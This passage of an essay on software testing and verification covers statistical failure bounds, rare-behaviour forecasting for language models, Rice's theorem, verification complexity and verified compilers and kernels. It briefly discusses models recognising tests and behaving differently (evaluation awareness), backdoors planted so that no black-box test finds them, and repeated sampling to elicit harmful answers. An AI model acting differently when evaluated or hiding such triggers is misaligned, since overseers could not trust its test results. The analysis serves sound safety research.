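Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then scaling the result back. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is self-employed with income from abroad, and the bank's engineers believe a certain fault can affect only these people. If 30,000 random applications from this group all pass, the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 within the group, and so at most one in 100 million across all applicants. Random testing across all applicants would need 300 million passing tests to establish the same limit. The result depends on the engineers knowing how common the group is and being right that the fault cannot affect anyone else, since the tests covered only this group.

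Bayesian methods combine test results with a belief held before testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, must more or less believe that before testing begins.

A conservative version asks the assessor for just one number, such as the probability θ that the software has no faults at all, and assumes the worst about everything else. The worst case is that faulty software fails at a rate only just above the bound b that the assessor hopes to establish, since such software is the most likely to slip through. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate exceeds b is then at most

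(1 − θ)(1 − b)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

If b is one in a million and this probability must be 5%, an assessor who starts 90% sure that the software is faultless needs about 750,000 clean tests instead of 3 million. One who starts 50% sure needs 2.9 million, so moderate initial confidence barely reduces the number of tests needed.

A proof could in principle justify a high θ. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such figures, a θ of 90% is hard to defend.

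The newest approach extrapolates from near misses. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses once may produce instructions for making a poison on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can measure this even when every answer so far was harmless, either by sampling many answers or by checking the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

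The method, which comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

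The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 9 million tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 3,000, so that −log p halves from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will succeed once in 55 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in seven. A test that only counted harmful answers would probably have found none among the first 1,000 prompts.

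Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts asking for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

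The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Those large misses probably involve very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. A smaller and more realistic trial sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

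This is much better than having no information, and it suits failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next. It cannot predict an isolated failure, such as a back door, because the ten highest scores contain no sign of it. The trials also stopped at 100,000 prompts, so applying the method to the billions of prompts it is meant for requires further extrapolation.

### A certificate for regulators

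*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a preprint from April 2026, proposes basing regulation on this kind of inference. It criticises laws such as the EU's AI Act for requiring developers to show that high-risk systems are safe without saying how safe they must be. Under its proposal, a public authority would set in advance the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to, ε. The developer would then earn a certificate by showing statistically that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. The certificate would be a checkable guarantee about the system's behaviour, with a stated probability of error.

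Two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, do the statistical calculations. RoMA takes a photograph that a network labels correctly, makes many randomly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, or can be made to with a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the score would cross a danger threshold, even if none did in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results, and uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

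Levy and Perl's example shows the difficulty. It is an automatic braking system with δ set at 10^−9 per hour, the figure used in aviation. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, but a thousand altered copies will seldom produce a result much beyond three. The tool tests whether the data fit a bell curve, but that test mostly checks the middle of the curve, and the answer depends on the far tail.

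Hoeffding's inequality requires even more photographs. Keeping the sampling error within 10^−9 at 99% confidence takes ln(100) / (2 × 10^−18), or about 2.3 × 10^18. At a million photographs a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the sample size beforehand, but they don't give it, and their braking example contains no measurements.

RoMA reportedly came within 1% of the exact answer on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where a slower program could calculate the true rate. That is encouraging for rates of a few per cent, but is no evidence that the tool can distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million. The average also leaves out photographs that the network gets wrong before anyone alters them, and those failures would surely matter to a pedestrian too.

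Levy and Perl concede several limits, including that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system. They also exclude fairness, so their certificate would not cover a lender's treatment of a poor district. The better part of their proposal is that an authority must state publicly how much failure it will accept. If a regulator told the bank that one wrongful refusal in a thousand was tolerable, 3,000 random tests with no wrongful refusals would meet the standard at 95% confidence, without assuming a normal distribution.

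### When the tests stop representing use

Every bound in this section assumes that the tests resemble later use, and use can change. Suppose the loan software wrongly refuses everyone who has recently lost a job and found another, and they made up one in 10,000 of last year's applicants. A sample of 3,000 would include none of them about three times in four. If a recession makes them one in 20, the same software wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, fifty times the rate that the bank thought it had ruled out. Jones and colleagues, like Levy and Perl, assume that the tester draws from the same range of inputs as the users.

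The bound fails more completely against an adversary, because p applies only to inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker with a back door chooses the input that opens it and succeeds every time, however small p is.

The system may also act differently during a test. Cen and Alur see an advantage of black-box audits in the results for AI being "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice", whereas people can change their behaviour for an auditor. The best-known counterexample comes from American car regulation, which is one of their models for AI auditing.

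In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Official tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published routine. The software monitored inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

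More laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars would have increased false confidence, because the cars were programmed to recognise a test and lower their emissions during it. Three thousand clean laboratory runs would have supported a bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate, and a million would have supported a much tighter one, while nearly all of these cars exceeded the limit on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions with portable equipment as they drove the cars on ordinary roads. Auditors of a lender can similarly check decisions on real applicants or submit test applications that look just like real ones. Language models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and AISI feared it was happening in its simulations.

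## Theorems that limit testing and verification alike

Volkswagen's software passed its laboratory emissions tests even though its code contained instructions to pollute more on the road. A program that reads other programs' code and reports whether they can misbehave might catch such instructions, but work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no such checker can be right about every program. This limit applies to automated proof as much as to testing.

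### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's result concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. This is a simpler question than whether a program will misbehave. If a checker could always answer it correctly, a programmer could use that checker to write a program D. D takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D is given its own text, the checker's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

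In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what a program does. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

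The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem. Take the property "Changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision", and suppose someone wants to know whether a program P finishes on an input w. They write a loan program with two steps:

1. Run P on w and throw away the result.
2. Approve the applicant if he is a man and refuse her if she is a woman.

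If P runs forever, the loan program never reaches the second step, so it makes no decisions and never violates the property. If P finishes, the loan program discriminates. A perfect checker for sex discrimination would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and no checker can do that for every P. The same proof works for other non-trivial behavioural properties, with a different second step.

Every proposed checker therefore gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least one program, though this doesn't show that any particular program is beyond checking. A tester who runs a loan program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find a violation if there is one. A verifier that works through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof that the program meets its specification, if there is one. Running both searches at once still wouldn't settle every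 case, because Rice's theorem implies that some programs never violate the specification but have no proof that they never do. For those programs, both searches go on forever.

### How lawyers have used the theorem

Kroll and colleagues discuss these results under the heading "The Fundamental Limit of Testing: Noncomputability". The heading is misleading, since the theorem applies to any automatic procedure that takes in a program and gives a verdict, including automated verifiers. They do note that an analyst cannot avoid the limit by both reading the code and running the program.

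A footnote in the article also cites Rice for a formal version of the argument that testers face too many inputs, but Rice's theorem and the number of inputs are separate difficulties. If the bank's software must answer within a second or count as having failed, then trying all 10^20 applications would settle whether it ever treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their sex. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, but the test would take millions of years.

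In his slides *Algorithms and The Law*, the law professor Deven Desai compares unlawful discrimination to a program crash and notes, correctly, that no tool can detect every possible crash in every program. He infers that testing an algorithm to show that it does not discriminate is "unworkable", even for someone with a precise specification and the complete system. But the theorem doesn't rule out an answer about a single program, which is what a regulator examining the bank needs.

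Desai adds that it is impossible to test whether a system did yield certain outcomes in the past. That does not seem to follow from undecidability. A decision that the bank has already made came from a run that finished, so an auditor with the same software, the same application and any random numbers used can repeat it. Auditors often lack a trustworthy record of these, and Desai addresses this problem by proposing cryptographic methods for showing that an audit log matches what happened.

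Both works recommend designing systems so that their makers can prove things about them, and Rice's theorem supports this recommendation. A programmer can choose to write only programs she knows how to prove correct, while an examiner has to take whatever program arrives. But for a system that already exists, the theorem limits automated verifiers and testers alike, so it gives no reason to prefer proof to testing. Desai lists search engines and spam filters among the systems in use that nobody designed for this kind of evaluation, and leaves open what to do about them.

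### Ways round the theorem

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that handles every program and always answers correctly. A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by handling fewer programs. If a programming language has no open-ended loops, every program in it finishes, and a property that involves only finitely many inputs becomes decidable. Some languages similarly prevent the memory error behind Heartbleed. But a restricted language also excludes some harmless programs.

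The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. Without outside input, a machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. But one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so this fact rarely helps with software. It helps more with circuits. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, report that engineers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states by model checking, an automated search for violations that can handle many states together.

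The other way around Rice's theorem is to let the verifier answer "unknown". Dafny's false alarm about the empty list, described earlier, was such an answer. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, so a verifier's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a definite answer about the programs people actually write. Rice's theorem gives no estimate of that. When the verifier cannot complete a proof, a person can supply the missing step or rewrite the program to make the proof easier.

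### Why neural networks are still hard to verify

An ordinary trained neural network performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons. It has no open-ended loops, so it always finishes, and if its inputs are bounded, a digital computer can represent only finitely many of them. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to it, though the theorem can apply to an agent that can run programs and store unlimited notes. Even so, a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, allows about 10^1,888 different inputs, which is too many to test one by one.

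A better procedure analyzes the network's units. The most common kind, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and it outputs z, and "off" when z is negative and it outputs zero. Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the whole network to one linear formula, valid for the inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A standard method called linear programming can then quickly check whether any of those inputs violates a linear specification, such as "the score never exceeds 0.8". A network with n units has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, and each may need its own calculation.

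Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a neural network has a violating input is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, because a single linear program can confirm a violation given the right pattern of on and off units. It is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a method that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all of those problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

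The translation starts from a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The solver must make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. One ReLU unit per clause can compute this, and the network adds up the results. With m clauses, the output reaches m only if all of them hold, so asking whether the network can ever output m amounts to asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) Proving that no violation exists means proving the opposite answer, which makes that task coNP-complete, the mirror image of NP-complete.

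The same paper shows that this predicts little about a particular network. Katz and his co-authors proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns can never occur. The networks have five inputs, and a single layer of 300 units with five inputs can produce at most about 20 billion patterns, whatever the weights. Several layers can produce more, but usually far fewer than 2^n.

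If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, worst-case hardness means that every verification method will be slow on some networks. This does not establish how large a network must be before verification fails, or whether the networks people train are among the hard ones. Programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT routinely handle very large industrial cases, although the same theorem applies to them. The theorem is more worrying when someone wants the examiner to fail, since that person can deliberately build a hard problem into the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for black-box testing, that under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can contain hidden misbehaviour that no efficient black-box test can find.

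### Claims that verification is impossible in general

Several writers have used theorems like these to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI, or even ordinary business software. Most of their conclusions go well beyond what they prove.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem to agents, which he treats as programs that act, observe and act again. He defines a standard of conduct as a set of "Good" histories of actions and observations. The standard must be non-trivial and "viable", which he intends to mean that an agent can always comply with it. His theorem is that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether the agent will always comply with such a standard.

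Jilk's theorem isn't quite right as stated. His formal definition of "viable" requires an acceptable action for each possible next observation, but his agents have to act before they observe. Suppose that Good conduct means calling every coin toss correctly in advance. There is a right call for each result, so the standard counts as viable, yet no agent can be sure of meeting it. A procedure that rejects every agent would then always be correct, so the theorem fails. It holds if at least one program can meet the standard whatever happens, which is surely the case Jilk had in mind.

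Jilk accepts that a person may still prove that a particular agent complies, most easily for one that never does anything. He expects such proofs to be laborious, because developers would need a new one after every change to the code, and a proof for an agent that learns would have to cover everything it might experience. He also describes an alternative, a "deontological governor", which is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes an acceptable one where necessary. Developers would verify the governor once, and the agent could then change without a new proof. However, the governor must always be able to determine whether an action is acceptable, which may be impossible if the actions include building a new agent.

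He concludes that people should stop using words like "guarantee" and "prove" about the safety of general AI. The theorem can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't rule out proofs about individual agents. His better argument is that people care about outcomes in the physical world, and nobody has a complete model of the world from which to derive them.

Symons and Horner claim more broadly that nobody can completely verify any software that does arithmetic. They start by counting the paths a run can take through a program. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30, far too many to test one at a time.

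This is the haystack argument applied to paths instead of inputs. A proof can often cover every path without examining each one. For example, a program that decides a hundred times whether to add a fee to a loan has 2^100 paths, but if no fee is negative, the total never falls on any of them.

Symons and Horner also argue that testers cannot rely on ordinary statistics, because the errors in some software don't follow any random variable. But the 3/n bound requires only that the tester choose applications at random, not that the errors be random. The objection is stronger for large climate simulators, which they mention, because a single test may require an entire run.

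Symons and Horner's main argument uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic from the early twentieth century. It implies that the usual kinds of axioms for arithmetic have infinitely many models, or structures that satisfy them, besides the ordinary whole numbers. They assume that verifying a program requires matching every model of the specification to some model of the software, and that each match is a separate step that takes at least some minimum time. On these assumptions, verification would never finish if the specification had infinitely many models.

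The argument wrongly assumes that verification needs a separate step for each model. A proof from the axioms holds in all their models at once, just as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers infinitely many pairs. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out complete verification of a program that adds one to any whole number.

Symons and Horner consider the objection that a specification need not include the strange models. They reply that nothing in principle excludes these models, and offer a second construction that supposedly produces infinitely many different models using only the ordinary numbers. It can't, because every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so a model in which a true sentence comes out false must contain something besides those numbers. They exempt arithmetic over a small finite range, and acknowledge that probably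 no practising scientist in the field has the goal they call impossible.

In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint, Yao (2025) argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of the paper's five main claims is that verifying the safety of a policy, the rule that maps a system's inputs to its outputs, is coNP-complete. This claim assumes that the type of system is flexible enough to fit any yes-or-no pattern on a large set of inputs, and that verification must rule out failure on every input. Under those assumptions the claim is plausible, since it resembles the result of Katz and his co-authors. But Yao infers that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe and that no clever shortcut will help. Worst-case hardness doesn't show that any given system would be that hard to check, because the flexibility assumption concerns everything a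 type of network could have learned, while a verifier examines one trained network.

Yao says that the problem remains hard even if some error is acceptable, and in one place defines error as the share of inputs on which the system is unsafe. If that share is weighted by how often each input occurs, n random tests with no failures can bound it at 3/n. Reaching a bound of one in a billion, a figure Yao uses, takes 3 billion tests with no failures, however large the network is.

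Another of the five claims is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume among all possible policies, just as a line takes up no area in a square. Yao compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target. Measure zero would matter if developers picked policies at random. Networks whose score ignores the applicant's sex also have measure zero, because the weights on that attribute must be exactly zero or cancel exactly, but a programmer can get such a network by deleting the attribute.

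Yao begins by arguing that nobody can provide enough examples of a safety rule unless they can already write the rule out in full. Yet the loan officer in the previous section can recognise a wrongful refusal without a complete definition of one. Yao also presents a theorem that the acceptable error must shrink to zero as AI becomes more capable. The theorem's stated assumptions require only that society's tolerance for catastrophe keeps falling, and a tolerance can fall forever from 2% towards 1% without ever reaching zero. The proof also relies on a much stronger assumption, that the potential damage grows without limit.

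In another preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the information in a string of symbols x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can. Hasan writes a decision as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. The theorem is that, for any fixed, sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n".

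To see why, suppose that the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program needs only the search instructions and the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large enough n, x would therefore have a description shorter than n, contradicting K(x) > n.

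The argument is correct, but Gregory Chaitin had already proved in 1974 that K(x) > n can't be proved even on its own when n is large, so adding "x complies" makes no difference. Hasan then states a corollary that drops the need to prove K(x) > n. He claims that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, and for many policies it is false. For example, a policy might say that the bank never lends more than the applicant asked for. Even if an application contains a million random digits, checking this rule only requires comparing two amounts, so a verifier can certify every compliant case without proving anything about complexity.

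Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which a simple checker can confirm. That may be good engineering, but if the corollary were true, it would defeat this remedy too, because some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

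## Proofs about programs written by people

Much of the software that pays out public benefits consists of rules that a programmer translated from a statute, such as "above this income, reduce the payment by this much". Such programs are among the easiest to prove things about, because their rules are all written down and most of them only compare and add numbers. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide how every possible program behaves, but it doesn't rule out proofs about programs like these.

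### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A precondition is a condition that must be true when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition is one that must be true when it finishes. For a function that calculates a monthly benefit, the precondition might be that income is not negative, and the postcondition might be that the payment is between £0 and £600. A proof shows that every run that starts with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true. If another part of the system passes in a negative income, the proof does not apply to that run.

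Loops need something more. Suppose a program adds up the arrears owed for n months, and the postcondition is that the total is at most 600n pounds. Nobody can check every possible n separately. Instead, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that is true each time the loop comes round, such as "after i months, the total is at most 600i". The verifier then checks three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when i and the total are both zero.
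2. If it holds after i months, and the next payment is at most £600, it holds after i + 1 months.
3. When i reaches n, the invariant implies the postcondition.

These checks cover a claim for any number of months. But the programmer has to choose an invariant that implies the postcondition. "The total is never negative" is also true on every pass, but it doesn't imply the postcondition, so a verifier given only this invariant would report a possible error in a correct program.

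### Searching for a violation

In a hypothetical scheme, a benefit pays £500 a month. When monthly earnings y exceed £1,000, it falls to 500 − 0.6(y − 1,000), but never below zero. A supplement of £100 stops when earnings exceed £1,500. The legislature wants to ensure that earning more never lowers anyone's total income (earnings plus benefit plus supplement).

To check this, a verifier uses a constraint solver to search for a violation, which would be two incomes a and b, with b higher than a, where the total is lower at b than at a. The solver treats a and b as unknowns and covers every income band that the rule creates. The total is y + 600 up to £1,000, then 0.4y + 1,200 up to £1,500, then 0.4y + 1,100 until the benefit runs out at about £1,833, and y after that.

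Two incomes can fall into four bands in ten ways, counting those where both fall into the same band. In nine of them, the conditions contradict each other. For example, if both incomes lie between £1,000 and £1,500, a violation requires 0.4a + 1,200 > 0.4b + 1,200, which would make a larger than b. In the tenth, a is in the second band and b in the third, and a violation only requires that b exceed a by less than £250. The solver returns 1,500 and 1,501, where the total falls from £1,800 to £1,700.40. Someone earning £1,500 would have to earn £250 more each month to get back to £1,800.

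Testing incomes at every multiple of £250 would miss this, because the totals at £1,500 and £1,750 are equal. Testing every whole pound up to £3,000 would find it easily, so for a rule with a single input, testing is nearly as good as proof. Real benefits also depend on rent, savings, family size and much else, and each added input multiplies the number of cases to test. A solver works better here because it checks a whole band of values at a time, though the number of combinations of bands also grows.

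One repair is to withdraw the supplement gradually. Above £1,500 it falls by 20p for each extra pound of income and reaches zero at £2,000. The rule now has five bands:

| Monthly income y | Total income | Gain from one more pound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £1,000 | y + 600 | £1.00 |
| £1,000 to £1,500 | 0.4y + 1,200 | 40p |
| £1,500 to about £1,833 | 0.2y + 1,500 | 20p |
| About £1,833 to £2,000 | 0.8y + 400 | 80p |
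| Above £2,000 | y | £1.00 |

Neighbouring formulas give the same value where they meet, so the total never jumps. There are 15 ways to place two incomes in the bands, and all of them lead to a contradiction. The solver therefore reports that its conditions are unsatisfiable, meaning that no violation exists. The result holds for every income because the bands together cover every income and each contradiction uses only the limits of the bands, not particular incomes within them. If the solver had run out of time, it would have returned "unknown", leaving open whether a violation exists.

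A supplement that fell by 40p for each extra pound would also pass. Total income would stay at £1,800 for earnings between £1,500 and £1,750, so people in that range would gain nothing by earning more. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the right property was chosen, which a later section discusses.

The proof is also about the formula, and a program may calculate something slightly different. Suppose the program rounds the benefit to the nearest pound. At an income of £1,000.83 the benefit is £499.502, which rounds up to £500. One more penny of income reduces the benefit to £499.496, which rounds down to £499, so the person ends up 99p worse off. A verifier would find this only if its description of the program included the rounding.

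### What fuzzing found in compilers

A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing 11 compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used Csmith, which Luu cited as evidence that bugs cluster. Csmith generates random C programs, and the testers compile each one with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the testers don't need to know the correct output in advance.

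They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program requires. Yang and colleagues found wrong code there too, but only in parts the proof did not cover. Six bugs were in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. Two more arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The testers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising parts, which the proof covered, whereas most of the GCC bugs were in the parts that optimise code. After about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find any wrong code in the development version of CompCert.

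This is good evidence that the proof did what its authors claimed. The tests were also useful, since CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end partly because of the bug reports.

Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no errors. He also tested GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with their optimisers switched off, and they did almost as well. GCC made one error in the first million programs, and neither compiler made any in the second. If a compiler passes a million such tests without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about three in a million, and a simple unverified compiler can nearly meet that standard.

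CompCert produces faster code than GCC and Clang do with their optimisers off. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to compile a few programs in a million incorrectly with their optimisers on. The limit also applies only to programs like Csmith's, which in 2011 contained no strings, recursion or floating-point arithmetic. So testing can replace the proof for someone who accepts slower code and a small error rate on typical programs, but not for someone who needs every program to compile correctly.

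Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked at bugs found in CompCert. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the machine instructions. One bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, affected four types of processor and made CompCert produce wrong code without warning.

Monniaux and Boulmé also describe faults in the specification that had not yet caused any harm. CompCert's correctness proof relies on a list of which registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) each instruction overwrites, and several entries were incomplete. The existing compiler happened not to store anything important in the registers missing from the list. If a programmer had added a common optimisation, CompCert would have generated wrong code even though every proof still passed. They recommend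 ordinary, systematic testing of these unverified parts, and think that academics focus too much on more theoretical gaps.

### What it cost to verify an operating system

Formal verification can take a great deal of labor, as the seL4 kernel shows. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what all other programs may do. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives figures for the first complete proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which about 20 went into the proof, so each person-year of proof work verified about 375 lines of code.

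Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the team thought it could repeat the work in under ten person-years. The paper also compares the cost with that of a strict conventional certification, which would have been about $8.7 million by an industry rule of thumb and would have given less assurance. Few government departments would pay for either the proof or the certification of a benefits calculator.

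The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 through the proof work. Testing did not replace proof on this project, but it took place before serious work on the C proof began, and some of it consisted only of student projects that used the kernel. Three years of testing with a tool like Csmith would probably have found many of the 144.

The proof had two stages, the first connecting an abstract specification to a detailed one and the second connecting the detailed specification to the C code. Establishing invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first stage. When the developers later added a feature that made up less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, repairing the proof took about a person-year, while a small, self-contained addition took less than a week. Benefit rules change nearly every year, so for a benefits agency this difference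 may matter more than the effort of the first proof.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines written directly in machine instructions were correct. A tester who runs the finished kernel exercises all of these at once, and may notice a fault in them without assuming anything about them.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

A distributed system keeps data on several computers that coordinate over a network, using a protocol that has to work even when machines fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three verified systems of this kind. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

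Some of these bugs arose because a proof rested on a false assumption about the program's environment. One system's proof relied on the network delivering every message exactly once, but the unverified layer sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, which contained code to avoid carrying out the same request twice, although its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In a benefits system, a similar change might pay somebody twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the specification to guarantee that a request would not be carried out twice.

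The worst bug in the tools was also in IronFleet. When the underlying solver crashed, the program that managed the verification misread the output and reported success. Any program would then appear to have passed, even one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked for bugs in the protocols, but found none. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes and the others were large products. Still, finding no protocol bugs is impressive, since protocols are notoriously hard to get right. A verified property can fail inside the verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it.

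The unverified code at the interface is usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code, the specifications and the tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So the proof had replaced much of the testing the protocols would otherwise have needed, and the testers could concentrate on a small part of the system.

Verifiers also need testing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how fuzzing with Csmith led to fixes for fifty bugs in Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn revealed that Csmith, which was supposed to generate only valid programs, sometimes generated invalid ones.

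### Two applications to public decisions

The United States awards tens of thousands of immigrant visas a year by lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to throw out the results of a draw because, due to a programming error, the software had picked about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. Kroll and colleagues redesigned this lottery so that applicants could check that the department had followed its own rules, without seeing anyone else's data.

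Their design uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the department publishes a string of digits that fixes a secret value without revealing it, and cannot later claim to have chosen a different value. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In outline, the lottery would run as follows:

1. Before the draw, the department commits to its program, the applications and a secret random number.
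2. It combines this number with one drawn in public, which nobody could have predicted.
3. The program uses the combined number to pick the winners.
4. Each applicant receives the result and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program produced it from the committed data.

Without the public number, an official could choose the random number alone, trying one after another until a friend won. The commitments prevent the department from changing the program or the applications once the public number is known.

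Unlike the proofs about CompCert and seL4, these proofs show only procedural regularity, which means that an announced rule was applied consistently. If the department had committed to the faulty program of 2011, every applicant would still have received a valid proof. To rule out such a fault, someone would also have to prove, or at least test, that the program gives equally placed applicants an equal chance.

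The computer scientist Denis Merigoux works on the earlier step of turning a statute into a program. Statutes often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others far away, but in ordinary programming languages, the programmer has to merge them all into one chain of conditions. *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a language that keeps the structure of the statute. The programmer copies each article into the file and writes its translation directly beneath, marking exceptions as exceptions. A lawyer can then compare the law with the code, article by article. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of applying one of them.

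Merigoux and his co-authors proved that the central steps of Catala's compiler preserve the meaning of the program. While translating the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. But no proof covers the translation of the French text into Catala code, which depends on lawyers and programmers reading the text correctly.
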